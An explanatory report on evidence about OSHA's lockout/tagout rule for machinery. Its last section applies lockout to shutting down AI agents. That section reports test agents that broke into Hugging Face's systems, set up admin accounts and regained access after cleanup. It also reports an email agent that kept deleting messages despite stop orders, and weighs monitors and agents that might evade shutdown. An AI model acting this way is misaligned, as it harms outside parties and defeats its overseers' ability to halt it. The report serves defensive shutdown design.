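Only 31 of the 592 incidents were lockout attempts that failed through human error. This category covers overlooking one of several energy sources, as well as other mistakes, such as locking the wrong switch. The 151 unclear cases could include more missed sources. If all of them were also failed attempts, the total would be 182, or 31 percent.

The share could be higher than even 31 percent, because a short summary can leave out a partial isolation. For example, the sample includes a fire at a food processing plant that killed 25 people, evidently the one at Hamlet. Bulzacchelli and colleagues correctly attribute it to a failure to de-energize a cooker, but they don't mention that the maintenance worker had isolated the hydraulic line.

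Missed energy sources probably cause a minority of lockout deaths, but nobody knows how large a minority. In NIOSH's smaller collection from 1983, also, only seven of the 59 accidents involved inadequate isolation or residual energy.

Bulzacchelli and colleagues also argue that lockout must work when people use it properly, since so few died after attempting it. But that conclusion depends on how often workers attempt lockout. If they rarely do, few would die after an attempt even if locks didn't help.

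Excluding the 151 unclear cases, 38 incidents followed some attempt at energy control and 403 did not. If workers attempt lockout on half of all jobs, a job without an attempt is about 11 times as likely to kill someone as a job with one. Attempts preceded about 9 percent of these 441 incidents, so the advantage disappears only if workers attempt lockout on about 9 percent of jobs or fewer. If all the unclear cases followed an attempt, the least favorable assumption, that threshold rises to 32 percent.

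Lockout is probably more common than that in plants with a working program, but it may not be in small workshops. The comparison also assumes that the jobs are otherwise alike, but workers tend to skip lockout on quick tasks such as clearing a jam, which may be more or less dangerous than a planned overhaul. Investigators may also be more likely to classify a death as lockout-related when no lockout was used.

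### Whether the rule reduced deaths

OSHA's 1989 forecast of about 122 fewer deaths a year assumed that the rule would prevent 85 percent of deaths from hazardous energy. The agency completed a review of the rule in 2000 and concluded that it was working and should stay as it was. OSHA relied on three sets of data:

- The United Auto Workers reported that lockout deaths among its members fell by 20 percent a year between 1989 and 1997, or 30 percent a year after allowing for growth in the share of members exposed to the hazard.
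- The United Steelworkers reported a 55 percent fall in lockout deaths at ten steel companies between 1990 and 1997.
- A study of Maine's wood-products industry compared 157 injured workers with 251 uninjured ones. The injured workers were about a third as likely to work somewhere with a lockout program.

The notice announcing the review is inconsistent about deaths among auto workers. Its summary says that deaths in the auto and steel industries fell by 20 to 55 percent "in the years since promulgation," but its text gives the 20 percent as an annual rate, which would amount to a fall of 83 percent over eight years.

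None of the three sets of data can show that the rule caused the improvement. The auto union's analysis covered only the years after the rule, so it can't show whether deaths were already falling. The steel union reported lockout deaths as a proportion of all deaths, which also changes when other kinds of death become more or less common. In Maine, employers with a lockout program may also have had better guards, training and supervision. OSHA acknowledged that the Maine data did not establish a direct link.

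The most careful test is by Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy*. They examined death rates from 1980 to 2001, covering ten years before the rule took effect and twelve after. Because the codes in the data don't identify lockout-related deaths, they counted all machinery deaths in manufacturing. Earlier research suggested that 43 to 76 percent of such deaths resulted from uncontrolled energy. They compared these with machinery deaths in construction, which is exempt, and all other deaths in manufacturing, neither of which the rule should have affected.

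| Death rate | Average yearly change, 1980–1989 | Average yearly change, 1990–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery deaths in manufacturing | +0.15% | −4.59% |
| Machinery deaths in construction | −1.08% | −4.53% |
| Other deaths in manufacturing | −2.93% | −2.71% |

The death rate in the top row was flat for a decade and began to fall in the year the rule took effect. But machinery deaths in construction fell almost as fast over the same years without the rule, so something else was making machinery work safer or changing who did it. The top row alone therefore doesn't show that the rule succeeded.

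The researchers then fitted a regression model to estimate how far the death rate shifted in 1990, after allowing for a steady trend over time, economic output, overtime, workers' education and the share of young men in the workforce. The estimated effect of the rule was an increase of 0.05 deaths per 100,000 full-time production workers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a decrease of 0.14 to an increase of 0.25, so they could not distinguish the effect from zero. The result hardly changed when they added the comparison groups to the model, let the effect build up over four years, or assumed that employers had started to comply in 1988, when OSHA published its proposal.

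The study was also small enough that it could easily have missed a real improvement. If OSHA's forecast had been right, manufacturing should have had 64 to 113 fewer machinery deaths a year. Bulzacchelli and colleagues calculated that they had a 50 percent chance of detecting the smaller drop and an 80 percent chance of detecting the larger one.

The confidence interval suggests that the study was more sensitive than this. The researchers equate 0.05 deaths per 100,000 with about seven deaths a year, so the interval runs from roughly 20 fewer deaths a year to 35 more. Even 20 fewer is less than a third of the smaller drop that OSHA's forecast implied. If the model is sound, the rule may have saved some lives each year, but far fewer than OSHA expected.

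The model estimates the effects of six factors from only 22 annual figures, and several of those factors changed together. Construction may also be an imperfect comparison, because electricians and mechanics move between industries and manufacturers may have sold machines with lockable switches to everyone. If the rule also made construction safer in these ways, comparing the two industries would understate its benefit.

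Bulzacchelli and colleagues offer several explanations for their result. Some employers were already using lockout before 1990, so the rule changed little for them. Others ignored the rule after it took effect, and it has been among OSHA's most frequently cited standards since the early 1990s. A drop in deaths that lockout could prevent could also have been too small to show among all machinery deaths, or a rise in other machinery deaths could have hidden it.

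The accident summaries are consistent with widespread noncompliance. In the 2008 study, workers had definitely not attempted lockout in 59.6 percent of the fatal incidents before 1990 and 57.2 percent of those afterwards. According to the study, its findings concern the rule and do not mean that locking out a machine is ineffective.

### What workers do

In *Observation and analysis of 57 lockout procedures applied to machinery*, Poisson and Chinniah (2015) watched workers carry out lockout in eight Quebec sawmills. Workers left out important steps and did some jobs without any lockout. The machines' guards also had serious flaws, so safety depended heavily on correct lockout. Workers are probably more careful when a researcher is watching, so they may skip even more steps at other times. Eight sawmills are too few to give a rate for industry in general.

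Some omissions begin on paper. Before a study of Quebec's towns and cities, researchers had reviewed 28 lockout regulations from around the world and 31 written programs from workplaces in the province, mostly factories. Chinniah and Burlet-Vienney (2013), in *Study on Lockout Procedures for the Safety of Workers Intervening on Equipment*, give the share that included each step:

| Step | Regulations | Workplace programs |
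|---|---|---|
| Shut down the machine | 50% | 48% |
| Isolate it | 46% | 74% |
| Apply locks | 61% | 100% |
| Release stored energy | 53% | 55% |
| Verify | 43% | 94% |

Every workplace program included instructions to apply locks, and nearly all included instructions to check the result. But almost half did not mention stored energy. A worker could follow one of those programs exactly, try the start button, and still leave a roll raised or a capacitor charged.

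For the municipal study, Chinniah and Burlet-Vienney visited 12 municipalities. Ten had a written lockout program, but six of those were still putting it into effect. Five of the ten had written their program after the provincial safety regulator intervened. Only seven municipalities used placards, which give the isolation points and steps for a particular machine. The largest cities expected to need about 3,000 placards each.

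Only one of the 12 municipalities had lockout procedures for mobile equipment such as snow blowers and salt spreaders, because most had begun with fixed machinery such as pumps in water treatment plants. Yet mobile equipment was involved in eight of the 14 serious accidents that the researchers had selected from investigation reports on municipal and similar work. There was no lockout procedure in any of the 14 cases.

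Some equipment was hard to lock even for people who wanted to. All 12 municipalities had trouble with the water valves under their streets, for which no locking device existed. One municipality used colored manhole covers to warn that a valve was closed and people were working on the pipes. Outdoor repair crews often had no placards or locks with them, so some municipalities kept both in the truck.

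Lockout was working best where employees had helped write the procedures. Several municipalities had hired outside specialists, who had to survey the equipment first because the electrical and mechanical drawings were out of date or did not exist. Municipalities that used their own staff for the survey kept the resulting knowledge, which later made troubleshooting easier.

For the doctoral thesis *Understanding the Control of Hazardous Energies on Machinery*, Karimi (2019) studied 14 Quebec organizations in different industries through group interviews, documents and site visits. Workers' practice was better than the written programs, which were often incomplete and so left new employees and contractors with poor instructions. Workers also neglected to read the placards. Locking out from memory may be safe until someone modifies the machine, but then a crew that doesn't read the placard can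 miss a new energy source.

Karimi found organizations using alternative methods with little training in them and without first assessing the risks. The missing risk assessments matter for the proposal to let US employers use monitored circuits more widely, because the case for those circuits depends on a proper assessment.

### What small workshops have in place

The best American figures come from small metalworking firms, which Parker and colleagues recruited through two insurance companies. Safety consultants from the insurers visited each firm, interviewed the owner, checked the documents and inspected 12 machines chosen at random. They then helped the firm draw up a plan, followed up after three and six months, and repeated the audit after a year. Of the 221 firms that started, 160 finished, and most of the rest had changed insurers.

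| What the consultants looked for | At the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lockable disconnect for each energy source (share of machines) | 87% | 92% |
| Lockout procedure posted at the machine | 9% | 35% |
| Posted procedure with steps for verification | 7% | 32% |
| Written lockout program (share of firms) | 68% | 86% |
| Records showing that all employees had lockout training | 48% | 73% |
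| Records of annual audits of the procedures | 24% | 54% |

Most of these firms had the hardware for lockout but lacked instructions. Nearly nine in ten machines could be locked out, but fewer than one in ten had a posted procedure. The figures for posted procedures exclude simple plug-in machines.

OSHA doesn't require employers to post the procedure at the machine, so some firms may have kept theirs in an office. But the consultants often met employees who could not find the procedure for a machine when asked. Workers may also have performed verification on more than 7 percent of machines, since a mechanic may test a machine out of habit. The consultants could not check this because repairs were too irregular for them to watch any lockouts.

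One question on the consultants' checklist was badly worded. The question was whether the procedure required workers to eliminate stored energy before applying the locks, but OSHA requires the locks to be applied first. A firm could have lost a point for having a correct procedure.

The improvements over the year were large, but the study had no control group, and the consultants who advised the firms also scored them. Firms with an owner interested in safety may have been more willing to join. Firms that set up a safety committee during the year raised their average score for lockout procedures from 6 to 50 percent, while firms that never had one rose from 4 to 18 percent. A committee may help, or the owners willing to set one up might have fixed their procedures anyway. The study did not measure injuries or check whether the improvements lasted.

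### The annual inspection

OSHA requires a yearly inspection of each energy control procedure, which should uncover these problems. The inspector must also review each authorized employee's responsibilities with that employee. If the procedure relies on tags, the review must also include affected employees. The employer then certifies the inspection in writing, naming the machine, the date, the employees involved and the inspector.

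A firm could meet the paperwork requirement without learning much. An inspector who reads a procedure at a desk and asks three mechanics whether they understand it will not discover that they always skip the air valve, but one who watches them lock out the machine might.

Three-quarters of the small metalworking firms had no records of annual audits when Parker and colleagues first visited. Karimi found that larger and more varied organizations in Quebec also lacked audit tools and often did not document their results. Karimi therefore designed a checklist that covers both preparing for a lockout and carrying it out. A panel of experts rated its content highly and six organizations tried it, but neither test shows whether it prevents accidents.

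### What citations measure

An analyst at a safety vendor counted 4,771 federal and state lockout violations in fiscal 2025, including 1,491 for energy control procedures, 1,000 for training and 920 for the periodic inspection. The vendor benefits if employers worry about citations, but the total is plausible. Federal inspectors alone cited manufacturers with fewer than 250 employees for 2,040 lockout violations in 2014, 9 percent of all their citations to those firms, according to Parker and colleagues.

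Failures in procedures, training and inspections account for 71 percent of the 2025 total. An inspector can prove these on an ordinary day by asking for a document, but usually has to arrive during a repair or after an accident to cite an employer for a lockout that did not happen. The most common citations therefore aren't necessarily for the most dangerous failures. A missing inspection certificate and a missing lock each count as one violation, and one badly run machine can produce several.

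The number of citations also depends on how many inspectors there are and where they go. If OSHA doubled its visits to sawmills, it would probably record more violations there even if the sawmills had become safer. Employers in exempt industries get no citations under this rule, however dangerous their machines are.

The violation count leaves out most workplaces. OSHA's 2000 review estimated that the rule covered about one million firms, so 4,771 violations in a year amount to fewer than one for every 200 firms. The 920 citations for periodic inspections are very few given that three in four metalworking firms had no audit records.

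## What lockout/tagout teaches about stopping AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions and start further tasks. Stopping an agent may leave other work running, much as turning off the case packer's main switch leaves the air pressure on. OpenAI faced this problem in July 2026, when agents it was testing went beyond their intended limits and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

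OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own account. The tests ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because they measured how well the models could find and exploit security flaws. Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and they looked for answers on other organizations' computers. Between July 11 and July 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's page of later updates, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

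OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the tests. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on June 27, and responders traced it to one of these tests. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. That decision resembles the most common kind of fatal lockout case, in which nobody tried to isolate the machine. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI took the affected service offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

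### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alerts. Automated monitors check the agents' written reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

This rule calls for a pause when there is doubt. Lockout does the same, since workers treat a machine as energized until a test shows otherwise. On June 27 the default was to continue, and the tests went on because nobody saw enough reason to stop them.

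The time limit is less impressive because OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. If notifying staff and stopping the agents both take the full time, the agents can keep working for an hour. The company is building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert, and tools that can halt every test of a given type. It is also writing clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Eventually, it wants shutdown for severe problems to be fully automatic.

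Finding everything that needed to stop took much longer than an hour. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, and the work went on for ten days:

- In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six groups of programs that the models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had set up, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages.
- Later that day, OpenAI blocked the test from running at all. It also cut off outbound network access for all workloads in that research environment.
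- By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down.
- On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved, along with models derived from it.
- On July 29, it shut down one more version of a model from the same family, which it had found after the July 23 report.

The version found last is the closest match to a missed energy source. OpenAI describes it only as "low-traffic," which suggests that staff overlooked it because it was doing little, not because it was evading them. A surveyor can miss a quiet air cylinder for the same reason.

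### Where the comparison comes from

TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* compares a kill switch for agents to the red emergency-stop button on a factory machine. The comparison fits the first few seconds of a response, but an emergency stop doesn't lock out the machine's energy sources.

The closer comparison with lockout is an inference from how machines and agents work. This includes comparing queued work to stored energy, and revoked credentials to an open disconnect switch, as is done below. Some writers on AI recommend similar measures for their own reasons. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026), a researcher at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, proposes a "coordinated shutdown" followed by an independent check that the work has stopped. Lu bases this on software design and does not mention lockout.

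### A worked example

Suppose a company uses AI agents to process supplier invoices. A coordinating agent divides the work among 12 subagents, and 40 more tasks wait in a queue. A scheduled job collects new invoices at 2 a.m. every night. If the coordinator stops, an automatic rule restarts it within a minute.

Two outside services also run automations for the company. The email provider creates a task whenever an invoice arrives, and the bank pays all approved invoices at 9 a.m.

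One afternoon, an employee notices that the agents are approving fake invoices and stops the coordinator. Everything else carries on:

| Part of the system | What happens if only the coordinator stops | Closest match in lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 12 subagents | They finish their tasks and take more from the queue | Motors with their own supplies |
| 40 queued tasks | They wait for any free agent | Stored energy |
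| Restart rule | It starts a new coordinator within a minute | Reaccumulation |
| Nightly job | It runs at 2 a.m. | A machine on a timer |
| Email provider's automation | It keeps adding tasks | Backfeed from another supply |
| Bank's automation | It pays the approved invoices at 9 a.m. | Energy from adjoining equipment |

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, lists the first row as a known type of failure. It describes subagents that keep running, unseen and unsupervised, after someone terminates their supervisor.

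If each task takes ten minutes and all 12 subagents have just started one, they will finish those 12 tasks and 24 of the queued ones within 30 minutes. A responder who used OpenAI's full 30-minute limit would therefore be too late to stop 36 of the 52 tasks.

A shutdown modeled on OSHA's six steps might go like this:

1. **Prepare.** The responder lists everything in the table, using records of the work each agent has started or delegated. Lu adds that agents must not be able to change these records. A log of the credentials in use can serve as a second survey. If it shows a credential that belongs to nothing on the list, the list is incomplete.
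2. **Shut down.** The responder disables the restart rule and the nightly job, then stops the coordinator. The coordinator passes the stop signal on to its subagents, which Reid and colleagues call recursive shutdown.
3. **Isolate.** The responder ends any agent processes that are still running, revokes the agents' credentials and blocks their network access. The email provider and the bank turn off their automations.
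4. **Lock.** Only named people can reverse these changes, and none of the agents has access to the system that controls them. If three people are investigating, the system could require each of them to approve a restart, as three personal locks would.
5. **Deal with stored work.** The responder freezes the queue, cancels the approved payments and removes any saved instructions that could start the work again.
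6. **Verify.** Someone else checks for running processes, pending tasks and working credentials. That person can also put a harmless test task in the queue to see whether anything picks it up, and check again after 2 a.m. and 9 a.m.

The order within step 2 matters. If the responder stops the coordinator first, the restart rule will replace it before anyone reaches the next item. In a more awkward example from Lu, a program starts a task when an agent's regular signal stops, so whoever stops the agent has to disable that task first.

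Notifying the affected people takes more care than it does in a factory. In the invoice example, they include staff at the bank and the email provider. The responder should notify them through a channel the agents can't read, because a capable agent might change its behavior if it learned about the shutdown. Lu recommends keeping monitoring findings from agents for a similar reason.

### Queued work and automatic restarts

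Queued work is like stored energy because it remains after the supply is cut. The 40 tasks are more like the case packer's raised platform than a capacitor, which slowly loses its charge. They will stay in the queue until someone deletes them or an agent takes them.

Agents can also leave behind things that are harder to recognize than a queue. On July 19, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the agents that left the material would not have removed it. This is why Lu's shutdown covers saved instructions, shared memory and altered settings as well as running programs.

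An automatic restart is most like the standby generator described earlier, so the responder should list the restart rule and isolate it before cutting anything else. The restart also resembles reaccumulation, but the remedy differs because a restart rule is a setting that someone can find and turn off, while workers may have no way to stop a valve from leaking.

### Stop messages

A stop message is like a control-circuit device because it signals the agent to stop but leaves its computing power, credentials and network access in place. It also works only if the model reads it and acts on it.

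Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta, had connected OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars, to a personal inbox. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that in February 2026 Yue asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. It started deleting messages anyway. Yue ordered it to stop twice, in different words, but it kept deleting them.

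Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes Yue's post: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." Yue had to run to the computer hosting the agent and end its processes by hand. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent had lost the instruction to ask for approval when its software condensed a long conversation to save space.

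This is one user's account. The agent may not have read the stop message because it was still working through a series of actions, or it may have read the message and continued anyway. A person watching an inbox empty can't tell which is happening. Ending the processes stopped the agent in either case, but this was easy only because the agent ran on a single computer that the user could reach quickly.

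*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests whether agents obey a halt signal that appears in the output of the commands they run, and compares this with a halt sent as an instruction. The agent has to notice the signal and then choose to obey it. The paper also cites Zou and colleagues (2026), who found that strong models still had difficulty handling user interruptions during long tasks on websites.

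In OpenAI's account, some of its agents found the others' messages, judged the activity unethical and refused to join in. Others paused when a fellow agent asked them to hold. This account does not support TechTarget's absolute claim that an agent with the option to ignore a kill command will do so. Agents sometimes stop when asked, but a safety measure also has to work when they don't.

### Cuts that an agent cannot undo

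A responder can isolate an agent by cutting its computing power, its credentials or its network access. Each leaves a different gap:

- Ending a process stops it whatever the model would have done next. It does nothing about copies on other computers.
- Revoking credentials shuts the agent out of systems that check them. However, some access tokens remain valid until they expire, so the cut may not take effect immediately.
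- Blocking the network keeps the agent from reaching other systems, but it can still change files on the computer where it is running.

Companies already sell products based on the second method. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft. It can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the order to halt holds even if an agent tries to evade it.

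That promise depends on the agent having no control over the system that enforces the order. During the July incident, agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and an administrator can often restore what another administrator has revoked. A revoked credential is therefore more like the monitored safety circuits described earlier than a padlock. It may be very reliable, but it depends on software that a person or an agent could change.

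The network can also fail when a responder needs it, and an agent that never receives the kill command keeps running. TechTarget recommends that agents switch to a blocked or limited mode whenever they lose contact with the control system. Similarly, the contactor on a conveyor motor opens and stops the motor when it loses control power.

Disconnecting a server from its power supply is the closest equivalent to opening a disconnect switch. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building a similar control into the hardware. AI chips would run only with valid authorization, so withholding it would cut off an AI system's computing power. The think tank acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need to be hardened against tampering and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

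### How laws define shutdown

California came close to adopting a legal definition of "full shutdown" for AI models in 2024. SB 1047, a bill on the largest models, would have required developers to be able to carry one out promptly, which meant they had to be able to stop training a model and stop running it and any derivatives under their control. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models.

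Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, so the definition has no legal force. SB 53, a narrower law that California passed a year later, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down.

Limiting the scope to what the developer controls was reasonable, since a developer can't switch off a copy of the model on someone else's computer. But that limit would leave a gap in cases like the invoice example, where the bank's automation can pay a fake invoice without any AI model running.

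Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. This requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

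The reference to a safe state is useful because stopping halfway through a task can itself do harm. But OSHA does not accept a stop button as isolation. Unlike OSHA's rule for machines, neither the California clause nor the European one sets out a procedure for listing everything that is running or for testing that it has stopped.

US federal guidance comes closer to lockout, although it is voluntary. In October 2026, the US standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which covers incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. Its sixth practice is to shut down undesired activity, and its seventh is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. Like lockout, the guidance treats stopping the agents and allowing them to restart as separate decisions.

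### Processes multiply

The comparison with lockout is weakest at the first step, listing the sources. A case packer will have the same seven energy sources tomorrow as it has today. The invoice system has 57 items to find (13 agents, 40 queued tasks, the nightly job, the restart rule and two outside automations), and that number may change by the evening.

With the same formula as for the case packer, and a 99.9 percent chance of finding each item, a list of 57 is complete 94 percent of the time. For a system with 1,000 processes, the figure falls to 37 percent:

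0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To have a 95 percent chance of listing all 1,000 processes, the responder could miss no more than about one in 19,500 on average. Nobody finds energy sources nearly that reliably. Software can search much faster and more thoroughly than a person walking around a machine, but only in the places someone has specified.

An agent that a responder misses can also multiply, unlike a spring that a surveyor overlooks. If the agent starts a copy of itself every ten minutes, and each copy does the same, there will be 64 agents after an hour.

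To limit this growth, Reid and colleagues recommend a time limit on every agent, so that any agent left without a supervisor eventually shuts down, and a ceiling on the number of subagents that can run at once. With a ceiling of 20, the missed agent could never grow to 64 agents. The time limit works rather like the bleed resistor on a capacitor. Both can fail unnoticed, so someone still has to check.

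### Energy does not hide

Unlike compressed air, an AI agent might detect a survey and move elsewhere. According to Axios, researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

If an agent evaded the search, the arithmetic above would be unreliable, because it assumes that the chance of finding one process does not depend on the others. A second independent survey, the best remedy for an incomplete list, would also be less effective, because an agent that knows how both searches work could evade both.

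The evidence from July is less alarming on this point. OpenAI cleared the agents' improvised message board when it rebuilt the affected service, and by July 8 other agents had set up a new one. They did this to solve their tasks, and OpenAI does not describe it as an attempt to survive a shutdown. Still, the agents found new routes when responders closed the old ones, and lockout procedures do not prepare mechanics for equipment that does this.

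### No meter for AI activity

An electrician can test a conductor and read zero volts, but no instrument can show that all AI activity has stopped. A responder can confirm only that particular processes have ended, particular credentials no longer work and no traffic is passing a particular point on the network. Lu notes that the independent check has the same limit, since it confirms only the conditions that somebody checked.

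Even so, verification may be easier than it sounds. Lu points out that checking one specific safety condition can be much simpler than the agent's task. A program can report whether an agent's process is still running without understanding how the agent planned to break into a server.

Monitors that look for bad behavior are less dependable. The absence of an alert doesn't prove that an agent has shut down, just as an unlit indicator light doesn't prove that a wire is dead. Axios reports that Anthropic, another AI developer, published results from running its own monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitors caught 20 of the attacks at least once, including eight that they caught every time, but never caught the other 20. Repeating the same test would therefore not have helped with half of the attacks.

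Responders could adapt the electricians' live-dead-live test by running a harmless agent that the monitor should detect, checking the system they shut down, and then running the harmless agent again. Reid and colleagues recommend a related test for human reviewers, planting known errors in their work to see whether they catch them. TechTarget suggests regular shutdown drills that measure response time and confirm that credentials stop working.

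### Planned work and emergencies

Lockout is for planned work, but OpenAI's responders had to draw up their list while the agents were still active. In an emergency like that, it makes sense to reverse the second and third steps, cutting network access and revoking credentials before shutting the agents down in an orderly way.

Lockout becomes more useful once the immediate danger is over and investigators have to work on a system that nobody should restart, perhaps for weeks and across many shifts. Personal locks, handovers and rules for returning a machine to service all address this. If OpenAI had required proof that the underlying problem was gone before its tests resumed on July 7, the agents might not have reached Hugging Face.

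A mechanic's personal lock protects the mechanic. In July, the people at risk worked for another company, which had no way to stop the tests and did not know they existed. The people who decided whether to keep the tests running would bear little of the harm. Personal locks work partly because they give that decision to whoever is in danger, and it is hard to see how an AI developer could do the same for every outsider its agents might reach.

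### Cutting a shared supply

A responder may not need to list every process if all the processes depend on a few supplies. Suppose the invoice company's agents, queue, nightly job and restart rule all run on one computing cluster, with one system that issues credentials and one connection to the internet. The responder would then have to find five items instead of 57: those three supplies and the two outside automations. With a 99.9 percent chance of finding each item, the list would be complete 99.5 percent of the time.

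Cutting the company's shared supplies resembles unplugging a machine instead of locking out each of its parts. SLAC exempts plug-in equipment from its lockout program only if it has a single energy source, unplugging it controls all the hazardous energy, and it cannot store any. The invoice system fails all three conditions. The bank and the email provider have their own computers, so cutting the company's supplies does not stop their automations. The queue also survives the cut, and the 40 tasks and the restart rule will still be there when someone turns the cluster back on. A shared cut gives the company time to make the full list, which it needs before it restarts anything.

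OpenAI's experience supports this. It cut outbound network access for a whole research environment on July 20, but nine days later it still had one more version of the model to find.

Broad cuts also stop unrelated work. If the company's cluster runs 500 jobs and only 13 of them are the agents, cutting its power stops 487 others, perhaps including payroll. Lu notes that the worse the records are, the harder it is to stop only the affected work. For services that can't stop at all, Lu recommends having a trusted replacement take over before anyone stops the agent.

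Besides cutting the network, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI says the effort came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research," though much of that cost was for strengthening its systems rather than for the shutdown.

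Factories make lockout less disruptive by dividing large machines into sections. Safety+Health's *Lockout/tagout and machine guarding* explains that a complex process may have dozens of energy sources, but a repair may affect only one section, which workers can isolate without a full shutdown. A company could separate its AI agents in the same way by giving them their own cluster, credentials and network connection. It would have to set this up before anything goes wrong, just as a manufacturer has to fit a lockable switch before the machine needs repair. The invoice company could then cut off all 13 agents without stopping payroll, although it would still need the bank to cancel the payments before nine o'clock.
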